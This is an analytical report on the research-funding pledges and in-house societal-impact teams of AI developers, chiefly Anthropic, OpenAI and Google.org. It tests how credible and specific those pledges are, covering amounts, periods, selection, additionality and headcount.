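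The size of the company matters for the same reason. A $100 million pledge is a serious sacrifice for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but a developer with $50 billion might spend that much on advertising without much thought. If rich companies can pledge easily and poor ones can't, a large pledge is mostly evidence of wealth. Employers in Spence's model also learn after hiring how productive each worker is, and correct their beliefs before the next round. The public can do the same with pledges only if it later learns who paid, which it often doesn't.

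### Programmes that exist mainly on paper

A developer is probably less likely to default outright than to set up a programme that has a name, a director and a web page but does very little. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt structures because society expects them and then keep those structures separate from their daily work, which they called "decoupling". Decoupled organisations tend to have vague goals, little inspection and missing data on results. In their examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore cure rates, and schools produce students but give little attention to how much they have learned. A developer could similarly count the workshops its research programme has held and never report what the programme found.

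Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling policy from practice*, studied large American companies that adopted share buyback programmes under outside pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Over six years, they found, programmes were more likely to remain symbolic where top executives had power over their boards. The same was true where powerful people in the company were more aware, through their social position or experience, that a company could adopt a programme without carrying it out. The second finding suggests that if one AI developer breaks a funding promise without penalty, others could learn to do the same.

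Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, who study how companies talk about social responsibility, are more hopeful about vague promises, which they call "aspirational talk". They argue that a company's words can change its behaviour even when it doesn't yet live up to them, because staff and critics later hold it to what it said. For example, an employee who wants a budget for research on teenagers can quote the chief executive's speech in a meeting. Meyer and Rowan lend some support to this argument, observing that people who publicly commit themselves to an organisation's ceremonies also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, and that an organisation which promises reform makes its present arrangements look illegitimate. If critics dismiss every vague promise, companies might respond by promising nothing, which would leave critics with nothing to quote.

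But the mechanism depends on people who are willing to press the company and able to make it listen. Meyer and Rowan also describe staff and outsiders who overlook failures to protect an organisation's reputation, so the same loyalty can hide the gap. And if an employee quotes a promise to "prioritise" research, the company can easily reply that it already does. Aspirational talk is most plausible as a first step that leads to a budget within a year or two. Until there is a budget, the talk is a reason to keep asking the company for a figure, but weak evidence that researchers will receive any money.

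### Seven tests for a pledge

The theory suggests seven things to look for in a pledge.

| Test | What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Stated amount, period and purpose | A sum, dates and a definition of the research | Without them nobody can identify a breach |
| Size relative to means | The pledge as a share of revenue or total research spending | A sum the company hardly notices reveals little about intent |
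| Record of payment | Dated payments to named recipients, on this pledge and earlier ones | Payments lower C, and a good record gives the company more reputation to lose |
| Additionality | The previous year's spending, and what is new | Relabelling an existing budget costs almost nothing |
| Independence of the researchers | Who chooses the topics and researchers, and who can block publication | A company paying for goodwill may avoid awkward questions |
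| Outside checking | An auditor, or reports from recipients | It raises q |
| Penalty for default | A contract or deposit that an outsider can enforce | It raises L |

Additionality is usually the hardest to establish because it requires a baseline. Schelling describes an American attempt in 1950 to use Marshall Plan aid to reward European countries that followed sound policies and penalise those that didn't. The agency in charge planned to raise or lower each country's allotment but had never fixed the original figures. Nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had received a bonus or a cut, so the plan was hard to believe. A developer that announces $20 million of "new" research funding without publishing last year's total creates the same problem.

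Doing well on one test also doesn't make up for failing another. Because the condition multiplies q by L, a severe penalty does nothing if nobody checks the payments, and perfect records do little if nobody minds a default. The condition leaves out additionality and independence, so a company could pay all $100 million on time, under audit and with a penalty clause, and still spend it on projects its own staff had already planned.

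## How much money have developers pledged, and on what terms?

The two largest pledges for research on AI's effects after release both concern jobs and the economy. The OpenAI Foundation committed an initial $250 million in May 2026, and Anthropic committed $200 million in June. OpenAI's for-profit company and Google's charitable arm have announced sums of $15 million or less at a time. Anthropic has also placed 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the price of its November stock market listing, in a fund for public purposes. When it announced the fund, Anthropic didn't reserve any of those shares for research.

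### Anthropic's $200 million research fund

In 2025 Anthropic launched a programme called Economic Futures, which made small research grants. In June 2026 the company announced a much larger successor. ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026) reported an "initial" $200 million for trials and evaluations of public policies that Anthropic considers promising, with few other details. On the same day, Anthropic published proposals for how the US government should respond if unemployment, then 4.3%, reached 5%, 10% or an unprecedented level.

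The June announcement also included $150 million for Claude Corps, a national fellowship. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic will pay the fellows and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, along with free Claude credits. The programme's purpose is to help communities benefit from AI, so only $200 million of the $350 million total should count as research funding.

Anthropic published most of the fund's terms in July, in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Grants will usually be between $5 million and $30 million, with more available for exceptional projects, and the fund won't directly support anything below $1 million. It accepts applications from universities, independent research institutes, policy research organisations, and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments. Individuals can lead a project only through an institution.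 The fund is open to applicants worldwide, though Anthropic acknowledges its suggested topics are somewhat centred on the US.

It has five priorities:

| Priority | Examples of what a grant could test |
|---|---|
| Workers and workplaces | Whether AI tools that staff help to design work better than tools imposed from above |
| Job transitions | Retraining, job placement, and apprenticeships in professions where AI has taken over the junior tasks |
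| Income support | Reforms to unemployment insurance, or unconditional payments that people can live on for years |
| Worker stakes in growth | Investment accounts and dividends, and who ends up bearing the cost of different taxes on AI |
| Public investment | Guaranteed public jobs, or wider access to AI-assisted legal and medical help |

Four of the five priorities are about remedies, meaning what governments and employers could do about AI's effects on people at work. Only the first is directly about the effects themselves. The economist studying junior office jobs would be measuring the problem that these programmes are supposed to address. Anthropic welcomes ambitious proposals outside its priorities, but her study would probably be too cheap to qualify, because a small team working with existing hiring records for three years may well need less than $1 million.

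Testing a remedy costs more because somebody has to pay for the remedy itself. Suppose an income pilot pays 400 people $2,000 a month for three years. The payments alone would cost $28.8 million, which is close to the top of Anthropic's usual range. Most of that grant would go to the participants. This is sensible, since nobody can learn how people live on a lasting basic income without paying one, but it means that the $200 million will support fewer researchers than one might expect from the total.

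If every grant fell within the usual range, the fund would cover between seven and 40 projects. Anthropic prefers large grants because it expects them to have the most impact, and because it struggled in the earlier programme to expand its capacity to manage many small ones. The second reason is less persuasive for a company of Anthropic's size, which could hire more grant managers or pay another organisation to run small grants. The agenda leaves some room for outsourcing, as Anthropic is interested in partners that could scale up a programme of small pilots. Until such a partner exists, a young researcher with a good idea that needs $200,000 has no direct way to get money from the fund.

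Anthropic's fund will also support research on policies the company proposed in its June framework, so Anthropic might favour studies that are likely to support them. The topics don't look especially self-serving, though, because they include taxes on computing power, automation and corporate profits, any of which could cost Anthropic a lot of money.

The agenda doesn't give a period for the $200 million. Anthropic could keep its word by paying out $100 million a year for two years or $20 million a year for ten. The agenda also doesn't identify who will select the projects. It invites applications but names no grantees, so in July the money was still only a pledge. Anthropic wants grantees to publish what they are learning at key milestones, which would give outsiders some sign of which projects were under way.

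### Anthropic's shares for public benefit

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund could be hundreds of times larger than the research fund, but its terms are looser. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced the fund and committed 5% of its shares to it, "subject to stockholder approval". It said the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

It is unclear whether stockholders voted. Eight days after the announcement, Anthropic filed the registration statement for its listing. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an analysis from a website built with Claude, quotes the filing as saying that Anthropic had already contributed 846,840,960 shares to the fund. Token Runner found no mention of a stockholder vote in the filing. Anthropic may have got approval during those eight days, or the contribution may not have needed it after all.

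Since the listing, a shareholder vote would be much less of an obstacle. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, so if they agree among themselves, they can win an ordinary vote without any other shareholder (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). In that case, public investors who dislike the fund can sell their shares but can't vote it down.

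The fund's holding was worth about $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, and about $75.3 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. That $5 billion difference is 25 times the whole research fund, and a bad week for the shares could erase it. The fund also couldn't sell its shares quickly without pushing down the price, because the holding is nearly as large as Anthropic's entire public offering of about $81 billion.

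The contribution hasn't yet cost the other shareholders anything, because their portion of the company shrinks only when the fund sells shares or gives them away. The shares legally exist, but according to Token Runner, Anthropic doesn't treat them as outstanding in its accounts while its own subsidiary holds them. C, the cost still to be paid in the promise-keeping condition, is therefore almost as high as it was on the day of the announcement.

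Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives away until it approves a separate governance structure, which the company said in October it would describe in the coming months. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic intends to be independent and free of any financial interest in the company. The trust provides some safeguard because it elects a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. But those directors still have to run a business that the fund's grants could affect.

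The later 2% steps are even less certain. According to Token Runner, the filing allows the board to add "up to" 2% each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. The first three thresholds are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. To pass a threshold, the shares must close above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it. Ninety trading days is more than four months, so the first step can't come before the spring of 2027. The board could add nothing, or it could add the full 2% each time, which would bring the total contributed to roughly 7%, 9% and 11%.

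It is unclear how much of this will pay for research. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) lists research into AI's economic impact among the fund's purposes, alongside support for nonprofits and communities. Anthropic's own examples are large donations to established nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. The company also mentions the $200 million it has "already committed" to studying and addressing the effects on workers, which is the research fund it pledged in June, and suggests that bolder approaches may be needed. If the board gave research 1% of the shares' value at the offer price, that would be about $700 million, more than three times the June pledge. But the board could equally decide, with good reason, that displaced workers need the money more.

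The listing could also change the board's priorities. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicted that new pressure for profits would test Anthropic's commitment to benefiting humanity.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has promised larger sums than OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that sells ChatGPT and makes its own research grants. In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion, initially for health and for technical work on making society resilient to AI's risks. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The $250 million for economic futures followed in May. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, which announced it, doesn't explain how it relates to either of the larger figures. It may well be part of the $1 billion, so adding the three together would be a mistake.

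Siddarth and Zaremba divide the programme into three areas. The first, measurement, comes closest to the research that PAI asks developers to support. The Foundation wants to find out whether the gains from AI go to workers through wages, firms through profits, customers through lower prices, governments through taxes, or owners of capital. Existing statistics may miss some of these gains, such as a useful free service that leaves people better off without raising their income. The Foundation therefore proposes to fund better labour data worldwide, including counterparts to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and up-to-date databases of what each occupation involves. It also plans to pay for evaluations of how AI can help people in different countries, especially poorer ones.

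The second area is support for workers and communities during near-term disruption, such as easier access to unemployment insurance, insurance against lower wages, and help with moving into new occupations. Siddarth and Zaremba want rigorous evaluation of these efforts, including whether people end up in better and more stable work. The third area covers more radical changes, in case wages become a much smaller share of national income. These include shifting taxes from labour to capital and creating public wealth funds modelled on those of Norway and Alaska. The Foundation is also interested in simulations that use many AI agents to model how an economy might develop.

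The measurement work would fill much of the gap that Anthropic's fund leaves. On subject alone, the economist has a better chance here, because the Foundation wants to know whether automation displaces workers or creates new roles for them. But Siddarth and Zaremba don't divide the $250 million between the three areas, so measurement could receive $150 million or $10 million. Support for displaced workers could absorb almost any amount, and much of that money would pay for aid with an evaluation attached.

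The announcement is also unclear about how much of the $250 million will go to external organisations. Its opening commits the money to "grants, partnerships, and direct work", but its conclusion describes the same sum as support for external organisations, while the Foundation separately builds its own team. If the team's salaries come out of the $250 million, external organisations will get less than the conclusion implies.

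Siddarth and Zaremba specified no period, grant size, eligibility rules or selection panel. They promised open calls and expected to announce the first initiatives later in 2026. The pledge named no recipients, so the first awards will be the earliest evidence of what the Foundation means by its three areas.

### OpenAI's own grants

The for-profit company has announced separate programmes, including the Economic Research Exchange and two sets of grants. The grants are small, but their terms are far more precise than those of the Foundation's pledge.

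OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company awarded 14 projects $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in usage credits. More than 400 people and organisations had responded to the call, so at most about one in 29 succeeded. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027. OpenAI has named every recipient and described the work each award supports.

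Only a few of the 14 projects study how AI affects people once it is in use. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will develop scenarios for how AI could affect employment and link them to warning signs in the data. The Centre for European Policy Studies will examine how Europe's workers, firms and regions share the gains from AI. Most of the others design policies or tools. The Progressive Policy Institute, for instance, will prototype insurance that pays out when a whole occupation declines, and a hospital in São Paulo will test an AI system that organises patients' records. Three are about security, including a plan for responding to AI systems that improve themselves without human control.

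These are worthwhile subjects, and OpenAI accurately presents the programme as policy development, but not all of the $2 million counts as funding for societal-impact research. Six months is also too short to follow workers through a change of occupation, though it suits a policy paper or an analysis of existing data.

OpenAI announced the second set of grants in September, committing $5 million to studies of how AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million for each project (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026). The priorities include emotional wellbeing, friendships and family relationships, differences between groups of teenagers, and whether safeguards work. Applicants from any country could submit proposals from 8 September to 6 October if they belonged to a research organisation or had relevant experience.

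A panel of OpenAI's internal experts and advisers reviews the proposals, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 13 November. The selection criteria are somewhat in tension. One is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavourable to AI companies. Another is how well the project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda, which gives the company some influence over the questions. OpenAI may also prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. This could be a way to get cheap product research, but it also directs attention to the product OpenAI is responsible for, where evidence of harm would be most awkward.

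The $1 million limit is enough for a serious study, such as the psychologist's survey of 2,000 teenagers. But OpenAI requires an update by the end of March 2027, with early findings where appropriate. If she received the award in mid-November, she would have less than five months to get ethical approval, obtain consent from parents and recruit the families. She might have a baseline survey to report by then, but nothing on change over time. OpenAI lets applicants propose their own completion dates, so it hasn't ruled out a two-year study, but it doesn't promise any funding after the first grants.

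OpenAI also limits overheads, the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, to 10%, so at least $900,000 of a $1 million grant must go to the project itself. Large American universities often charge much more than 10% and would have to cover the difference themselves. Grantees must give OpenAI a final report but don't have to publish their findings.

### Google.org

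Google's charitable arm, Google.org, has funded outside research on AI since before the other programmes began. Google launched its Digital Futures Project in 2023, and in April 2026 Google.org added $15 million to the associated fund, bringing the total to more than $35 million (Johnson, 2026, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*). The money goes to think tanks and academic institutions, and new recipients include American Compass, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Urban Institute and Chile's national AI centre, CENIA.

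The new money covers three subjects. The first is work and the economy, including AI's effects on labour markets, especially in manufacturing and healthcare. The second is innovation and infrastructure, including the energy needed "to power AI leadership" and how advances in this area can make countries more competitive. The third is security and governance, including rules for responsible innovation and the use of AI to protect important institutions.

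Only the first subject is clearly about what AI does to people. The second is about what it would take to expand AI infrastructure, on the assumption that it should expand. Whether a new data centre raises a town's electricity bills or strains its water supply is a different question, though a recipient might well study both. Johnson describes the recipients as independent and wants their work to help make AI beneficial for everyone, but the topics focus more on opportunities for the industry and for countries that want to lead it.

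Johnson doesn't say how much each recipient will get, how long the grants will last or how the money will be divided among the three subjects. She also doesn't mention an open call or explain how researchers could apply. If Google.org divided the new money equally among the subjects, labour research and the related economic questions would get $5 million.

### The terms side by side

| Funder and programme | Amount | Period | Purpose | Who may apply | Who chooses | What is left unsaid |
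|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google.org, Digital Futures Fund (April 2026) | $15m, making over $35m since 2023 | Not stated | Work, infrastructure, security and governance | Recipients are think tanks and academic institutions; no open call mentioned | Not stated | Amount per recipient and per subject |
| OpenAI Foundation, economic futures (May 2026) | Initial $250m | Not stated | Measuring economic change, helping workers, long-term security | External organisations; open calls promised | Not stated | Split between areas; whether staff costs count |
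| Anthropic, Economic Futures Research Fund (June 2026) | $200m; usual grants $5m to $30m, minimum $1m | Not stated | Testing responses to AI's economic effects | Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits | Not stated in the agenda | Spending per year |
| OpenAI, policy grants (August 2026) | $1m in cash and up to $1m in credits | Six months | Policy ideas on economic opportunity and resilience | Closed, after more than 400 responses | Not stated | Amount per project |
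| OpenAI, research on teenagers (September 2026) | $5m; up to $1m each | Update due by March 2027; no common end date | Effects of AI on people aged 13 to 17 | Researchers with an institution or relevant experience | Internal experts and advisers | Names of the panel; any later funding |
| Anthropic, Public Benefit Fund (October 2026) | 5% of shares, about $70bn at the offer price, with possible additions | None | Public benefit, possibly including research | No application process announced | Anthropic's board for now | Share for research; permanent governance; whether stockholders voted |

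The smallest programmes have the clearest terms. OpenAI's $1 million in policy grants came with a list of recipients and a date for the results, and its teenage research programme had deadlines for both the applicants and the company. Neither the Foundation's $250 million nor Anthropic's $200 million came with an end date, partly because large programmes take longer to set up and fixing every detail in advance might waste money on the wrong projects. But a funder can leave its topics open and still commit to spending, say, $50 million a year. Without some schedule, nobody can tell whether a funder that has spent little is starting slowly or has broken its promise.

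The table covers only four funders. PAI's 2025 examples of support for outside researchers also include Cohere, Meta and Microsoft. If a company isn't in the table, as with those three and Amazon, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that doesn't mean it has pledged nothing.

### Jobs attract most of the money

The two large pledges devote $450 million to AI's economic effects. OpenAI's programme for teenagers has $5 million and is the only one of the six dedicated to how AI affects its users' emotional and social lives.

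The ratio exaggerates the difference in how much research will get done. The economic funding includes aid to workers, and a single income pilot could cost more than five times the whole teenage programme. If OpenAI awards five grants of $1 million and Anthropic awards 15 grants averaging about $13 million, Anthropic will fund three times as many projects. Wellbeing research has some other funding too, including Anthropic's separate grants for independent research on its users' wellbeing. Even so, economists have much more money to compete for than psychologists.

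Some of the preference for jobs is easy to defend. Mass unemployment would harm a huge number of people, and governments would need to test policies beforehand, because a three-year pilot started during the crisis would be little help. Executives at AI developers also seem to take the possibility seriously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that AI could disrupt work more than earlier technologies did, and for longer.

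Politics probably contributed as well. Shortly before Anthropic announced its $200 million, OpenAI's chief executive met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public a stake in AI companies, ABC News reported. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would meet AI executives to talk about "giving back" to the public. A developer facing those demands gains more from a large programme on sharing the economic benefits of AI than from one on loneliness.

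Legal risk may push in the same direction. Job losses from AI result from decisions by thousands of employers, so a study that finds fewer junior jobs is hard to use against one developer. But if a study finds that ChatGPT harms teenagers who use it, it could end up in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The obvious objection is that OpenAI is paying for research on exactly that subject, though legal risk may still help explain why the sum is $5 million.

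Education gets some support, but mainly as preparation for work. Anthropic's agenda includes trials of school and university teaching methods that might help students in a changed labour market, and these trials would follow the students into employment. The agenda doesn't list research on whether pupils learn less when a chatbot does their homework, though many teachers would ask that first. A team could propose such a study outside the priorities if it cost at least $1 million.

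The programmes cover environmental effects less well, and none of the six has a budget for measuring AI's carbon emissions or water use. Google.org's infrastructure theme includes energy, and one of OpenAI's policy grants funds the Abundance Institute to compare how American states can expand electricity supply for data centres while producing local benefits. Anthropic would fund experiments in communities that host large AI facilities, but the examples it gives are investments in jobs, public services and amenities. A hydrologist who wanted to measure a data centre's effect on a local aquifer would have trouble fitting her proposal into any of these programmes.

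The published priorities don't include the people who label training data and moderate content for AI companies. They also omit discrimination by AI systems, although bias was one of the few societal risks named in the White House commitments. Research on these subjects would cost much less than an income pilot. Ten studies at $500,000 each would cost $5 million, a sixth of one large Anthropic grant.

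## Who inside the companies does this research?

Developers also employ people to study the effects of AI, but the public knows less about this in-house research than about the grants. A grant usually comes with an announcement and a sum, whereas researchers' salaries are included in a company's general costs. Even the company may struggle to separate these salaries from its other costs. At Anthropic, for example, the public-benefit work kept in-house also has commercial value, and an economist may spend the morning on a public report and the afternoon advising a product team.

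### Anthropic's teams

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team is the best-documented example. In December 2025 it had nine of the company's more than 2,000 staff, or less than 0.5%, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, an article in The Verge. Its founder, Deep Ganguli, said that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise, and to share them with Anthropic's leaders and the public. The team has written about persuasion, discrimination, elections and the economy. Its web page, *Societal Impacts*, also lists a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI.

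A separate economics team at Anthropic produces the Economic Index, funds outside research and advises the company. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September 2026 that he wanted to help the company understand the trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interest in its own decisions (The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026)). In one project, he is studying whether the company can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, though he said he didn't know whether that was possible.

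In March 2026, Anthropic merged both teams and its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, into a new Anthropic Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder who became Head of Public Benefit, leads the institute. Anthropic named three founding recruits but did not state the institute's headcount, budget or share of computing power. One of the three, the economist Anton Korinek, is on leave from the University of Virginia, so his post may be temporary.

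The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the Institute's staff at around 30. That figure covers all three teams, so it does not show that the nine-person team tripled. One of the three, the red team, mostly studies what models can do rather than what happens to the people who use them.

The Institute still existed in the autumn. In September the economics team published *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030, under the Institute's web address, and in November Anthropic's *Economics* page linked to the Institute. Anthropic's research pages still listed the three teams separately, so the merger doesn't seem to have dissolved them.

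### OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta

At least two parts of OpenAI do this research. One is a team led by its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, that studies how AI affects jobs. *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026) reported that he was recruiting for the team in August 2026.

Research on wellbeing, learning, social connection and trust appears elsewhere, in the Product Policy team, which writes rules for how people may build and use OpenAI's technology. *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, an OpenAI job listing open in December 2026, was for a senior scientist to run experiments and analyse data from the company's products. The work will inform product and policy decisions and contribute to outside publications "where appropriate". The psychologist studying teenagers might want this data, but she would have to accept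 that the company may decide not to publish some of her findings.

Siddarth and Zaremba said the OpenAI Foundation was building a team. That team works for a separate legal entity from the company, so anyone counting OpenAI's research staff should count it separately.

Less information is available about the other large developers. The Verge reported that the Societal Impacts team had no direct equivalent at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors. Microsoft and Google have still done such research, and PAI's examples included Microsoft's study with LinkedIn and Google's work on labour. At companies that large, the researchers may work in a research laboratory, a policy office or a product group, and an outsider could only estimate their number from job titles and author lists.

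| Group | Leader | Headcount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Societal Impacts | Deep Ganguli | 9 in December 2025 | Journalist |
| Anthropic, economics | Peter McCrory | No separate figure | None |
| Anthropic Institute, including both teams above | Jack Clark | About 30 at its launch | Journalist |
| OpenAI, economic research | Ronnie Chatterji | No figure in the August report | None |
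| OpenAI, social research in Product Policy | Not named in the job listing | At least one advertised post | Company |
| Google and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta | No single leader identified | No reliable estimate | None |

### Why headcount misleads

Suppose a developer announces an institute of 40 people to study AI's effects on society. Eighteen of them attack models before release, six write speeches and organise events, eight spend half their time on research and half advising product managers, and eight do research full time. The institute has the equivalent of 12 full-time impact researchers. The institute also hires a survey firm whose interviewers do as much work as five full-time employees, which raises the full-time equivalent to 17 but leaves the headcount at 40.

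Research is particularly hard to separate from communication. Anthropic said at the Institute's launch that it was hiring analytical staff to connect parts of its research and "broadcast our work to the world". Findings need to be explained to the public, and doing that well may take real analysis, but hiring people to do it wouldn't produce new evidence about how AI affects teenagers or junior office workers.

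A team's share of the workforce can also be misleading. Anthropic tripled in size in about a year, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (华尔街见闻, 2026). If a research team doubled while the company tripled, the team's share would fall by a third, even though the team could do twice as much work.

AI tools also make headcount harder to interpret. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, AI agents under employees' direct guidance worked six hours for every hour the employees worked themselves. In the company's research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, and engineers were each submitting about five times as many code changes as in December 2025, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. A nine-person team with these tools could plausibly do what once took a much larger one.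 Without them, nine full-time interviewers would need about two and a half years to interview 81,000 people for half an hour each.

But an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, because even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that agents waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. The number of people therefore still limits how much research a team can check. AI also can't shorten the two years the psychologist wants to spend following the teenagers in her study, though it could sort her interview transcripts in an afternoon.

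The productivity figures come from a company that sells the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) recounts that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing in the Guardian, which noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. Some of the figures also rely on a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, but the engineers weren't randomly assigned to those groups, a limitation acknowledged in the study.

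The same study relied on access that in-house researchers have and outsiders usually lack. Its four authors used employment records, calendars, hiring scorecards, records of AI use and 17 long interviews with staff, and found that junior positions had fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires since early 2025. A university economist would have had great difficulty getting that material from any large company, let alone permission to publish the result.

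### What would be more useful to know

A developer could report full-time equivalents by function, with separate lines for testing before release, research on effects after release, policy advice and communications. It could also report the cost of contractors and the team's share of computing power. OpenAI once disclosed such a share when it promised computing power to its Superalignment safety team. These figures would reveal little to a rival. They would suit an annual document because readers could compare the same categories each year. Anthropic plans to publish a new edition of its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) every year.

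Staff numbers measure only what goes into the research. To learn whether anybody acts on it, outsiders would need a list of the product decisions that findings had changed. Anthropic says on its website that it uses the Societal Impacts team's findings to change Claude's behaviour, design new tests and improve products. A summary of *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), an episode of the podcast Decoder with Nilay Patel, described the same team as struggling to make its findings directly influence product development. Neither source is strong evidence. Anthropic later recruited Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic impacts at OpenAI, to connect its economics research to model training, which suggests that it saw room for improvement.

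A useful entry on such a list might read: "In March the team found that teenagers who used the chatbot after midnight slept less. In May we added a reminder to take a break. By September, use after midnight had fallen by 8%." The company should also report how many recommendations it rejected, because otherwise a team whose advice it ignored 19 times out of 20 could look influential. It could publish that number without giving its reasons, some of which would be commercially sensitive.

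### Counting papers instead

Companies publish papers more readily than staffing figures, so papers offer an indirect measure of where their researchers spend time. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of a language model, Strauss, Moure and colleagues classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

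Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper by its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On that basis, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. They then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk uses and problems, and found 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%).

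| Area | Examples of search terms | Company papers | University papers | Share also classed as safety and reliability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Hospital, clinician | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Misinformation | Phishing, disinformation | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Accuracy | Hallucinations, coding errors | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Finance | Financial | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Disclosure | Audits, model cards | 7 | 15 | 85% |
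| Influence on behaviour | Sycophancy, persuasion | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Commercial | Marketing, hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | Copyright law, data attribution | 2 | 3 | 94% |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies increasingly concentrate on work before release, mainly testing models and alignment (training them to behave as intended). Even among papers on testing and evaluation, they estimate that only around 15% to 35% dealt substantively with models in use. Only four papers in the collection covered moderation and filtering, which are among the main safeguards in a released product. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or the relationships that people form with chatbots.

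The 4% figure is the share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those about making models more capable, that mention one of the search terms. It is easy to misquote as the share of corporate research that studies AI after release. As an estimate of that share, it is too high in one respect, because a paper about a model that reads financial reports would match "financial" without studying any harm. The low share of finance papers classed as safety research suggests that this happened often.

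In another respect the figure is too low, because the search terms leave out unemployment, wages, loneliness, education and electricity use, which are central to societal-impact research. The economist's paper on junior office jobs would count if its abstract mentioned hiring, but the psychologist's paper on loneliness probably wouldn't.

The figure is also a poor guide to individual companies. Google and its DeepMind laboratory account for 969 of the company papers and Microsoft for 369, together 88%. OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62, so Anthropic could have doubled its impact research without much effect on the total. Meta also has 64, but that number is probably too low because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's own website.

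Counting papers also has more general problems. A short blog post by Anthropic or OpenAI could count as much as a three-year study, while the reports accompanying new models didn't count. The counts also miss research that a company keeps to itself. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. A fall in publications could therefore mean less research or more secrecy. Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of deployed products on commercial incentives and on a school of thought that emphasises catastrophic risks from the models themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but the counts can't show how much either one matters.

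In November 2026, Anthropic's research pages listed 25 posts under Societal Impacts and 26 under Economics. Together these made up 23% of the 221 posts across its seven teams, the same share as Alignment, which had 51. This newer count is rough, because some posts may appear under more than one team. It also counts posts by team, so it isn't comparable with the 4%, which came from a word search. Still, research on people and the economy appears to be a substantial part of what Anthropic publishes, even though the Societal Impacts team was tiny.

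### Teams that companies closed or merged

A company that never committed to employing a set number of researchers can close their team without breaking a promise. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its products. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Meta said those employees would continue to support responsible development across the company.

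OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human work. OpenAI moved the team's members to other teams. The economic researchers, who had been part of the group until recently, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist.

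These closures are only indirect evidence about societal-impact research. Microsoft's team mainly helped designers and engineers apply ethical principles to products, and much of Meta's team worked on issues such as fairness in AI systems. Losing these people could still weaken research on effects after release, because they knew the products and had reason to ask awkward questions about them.

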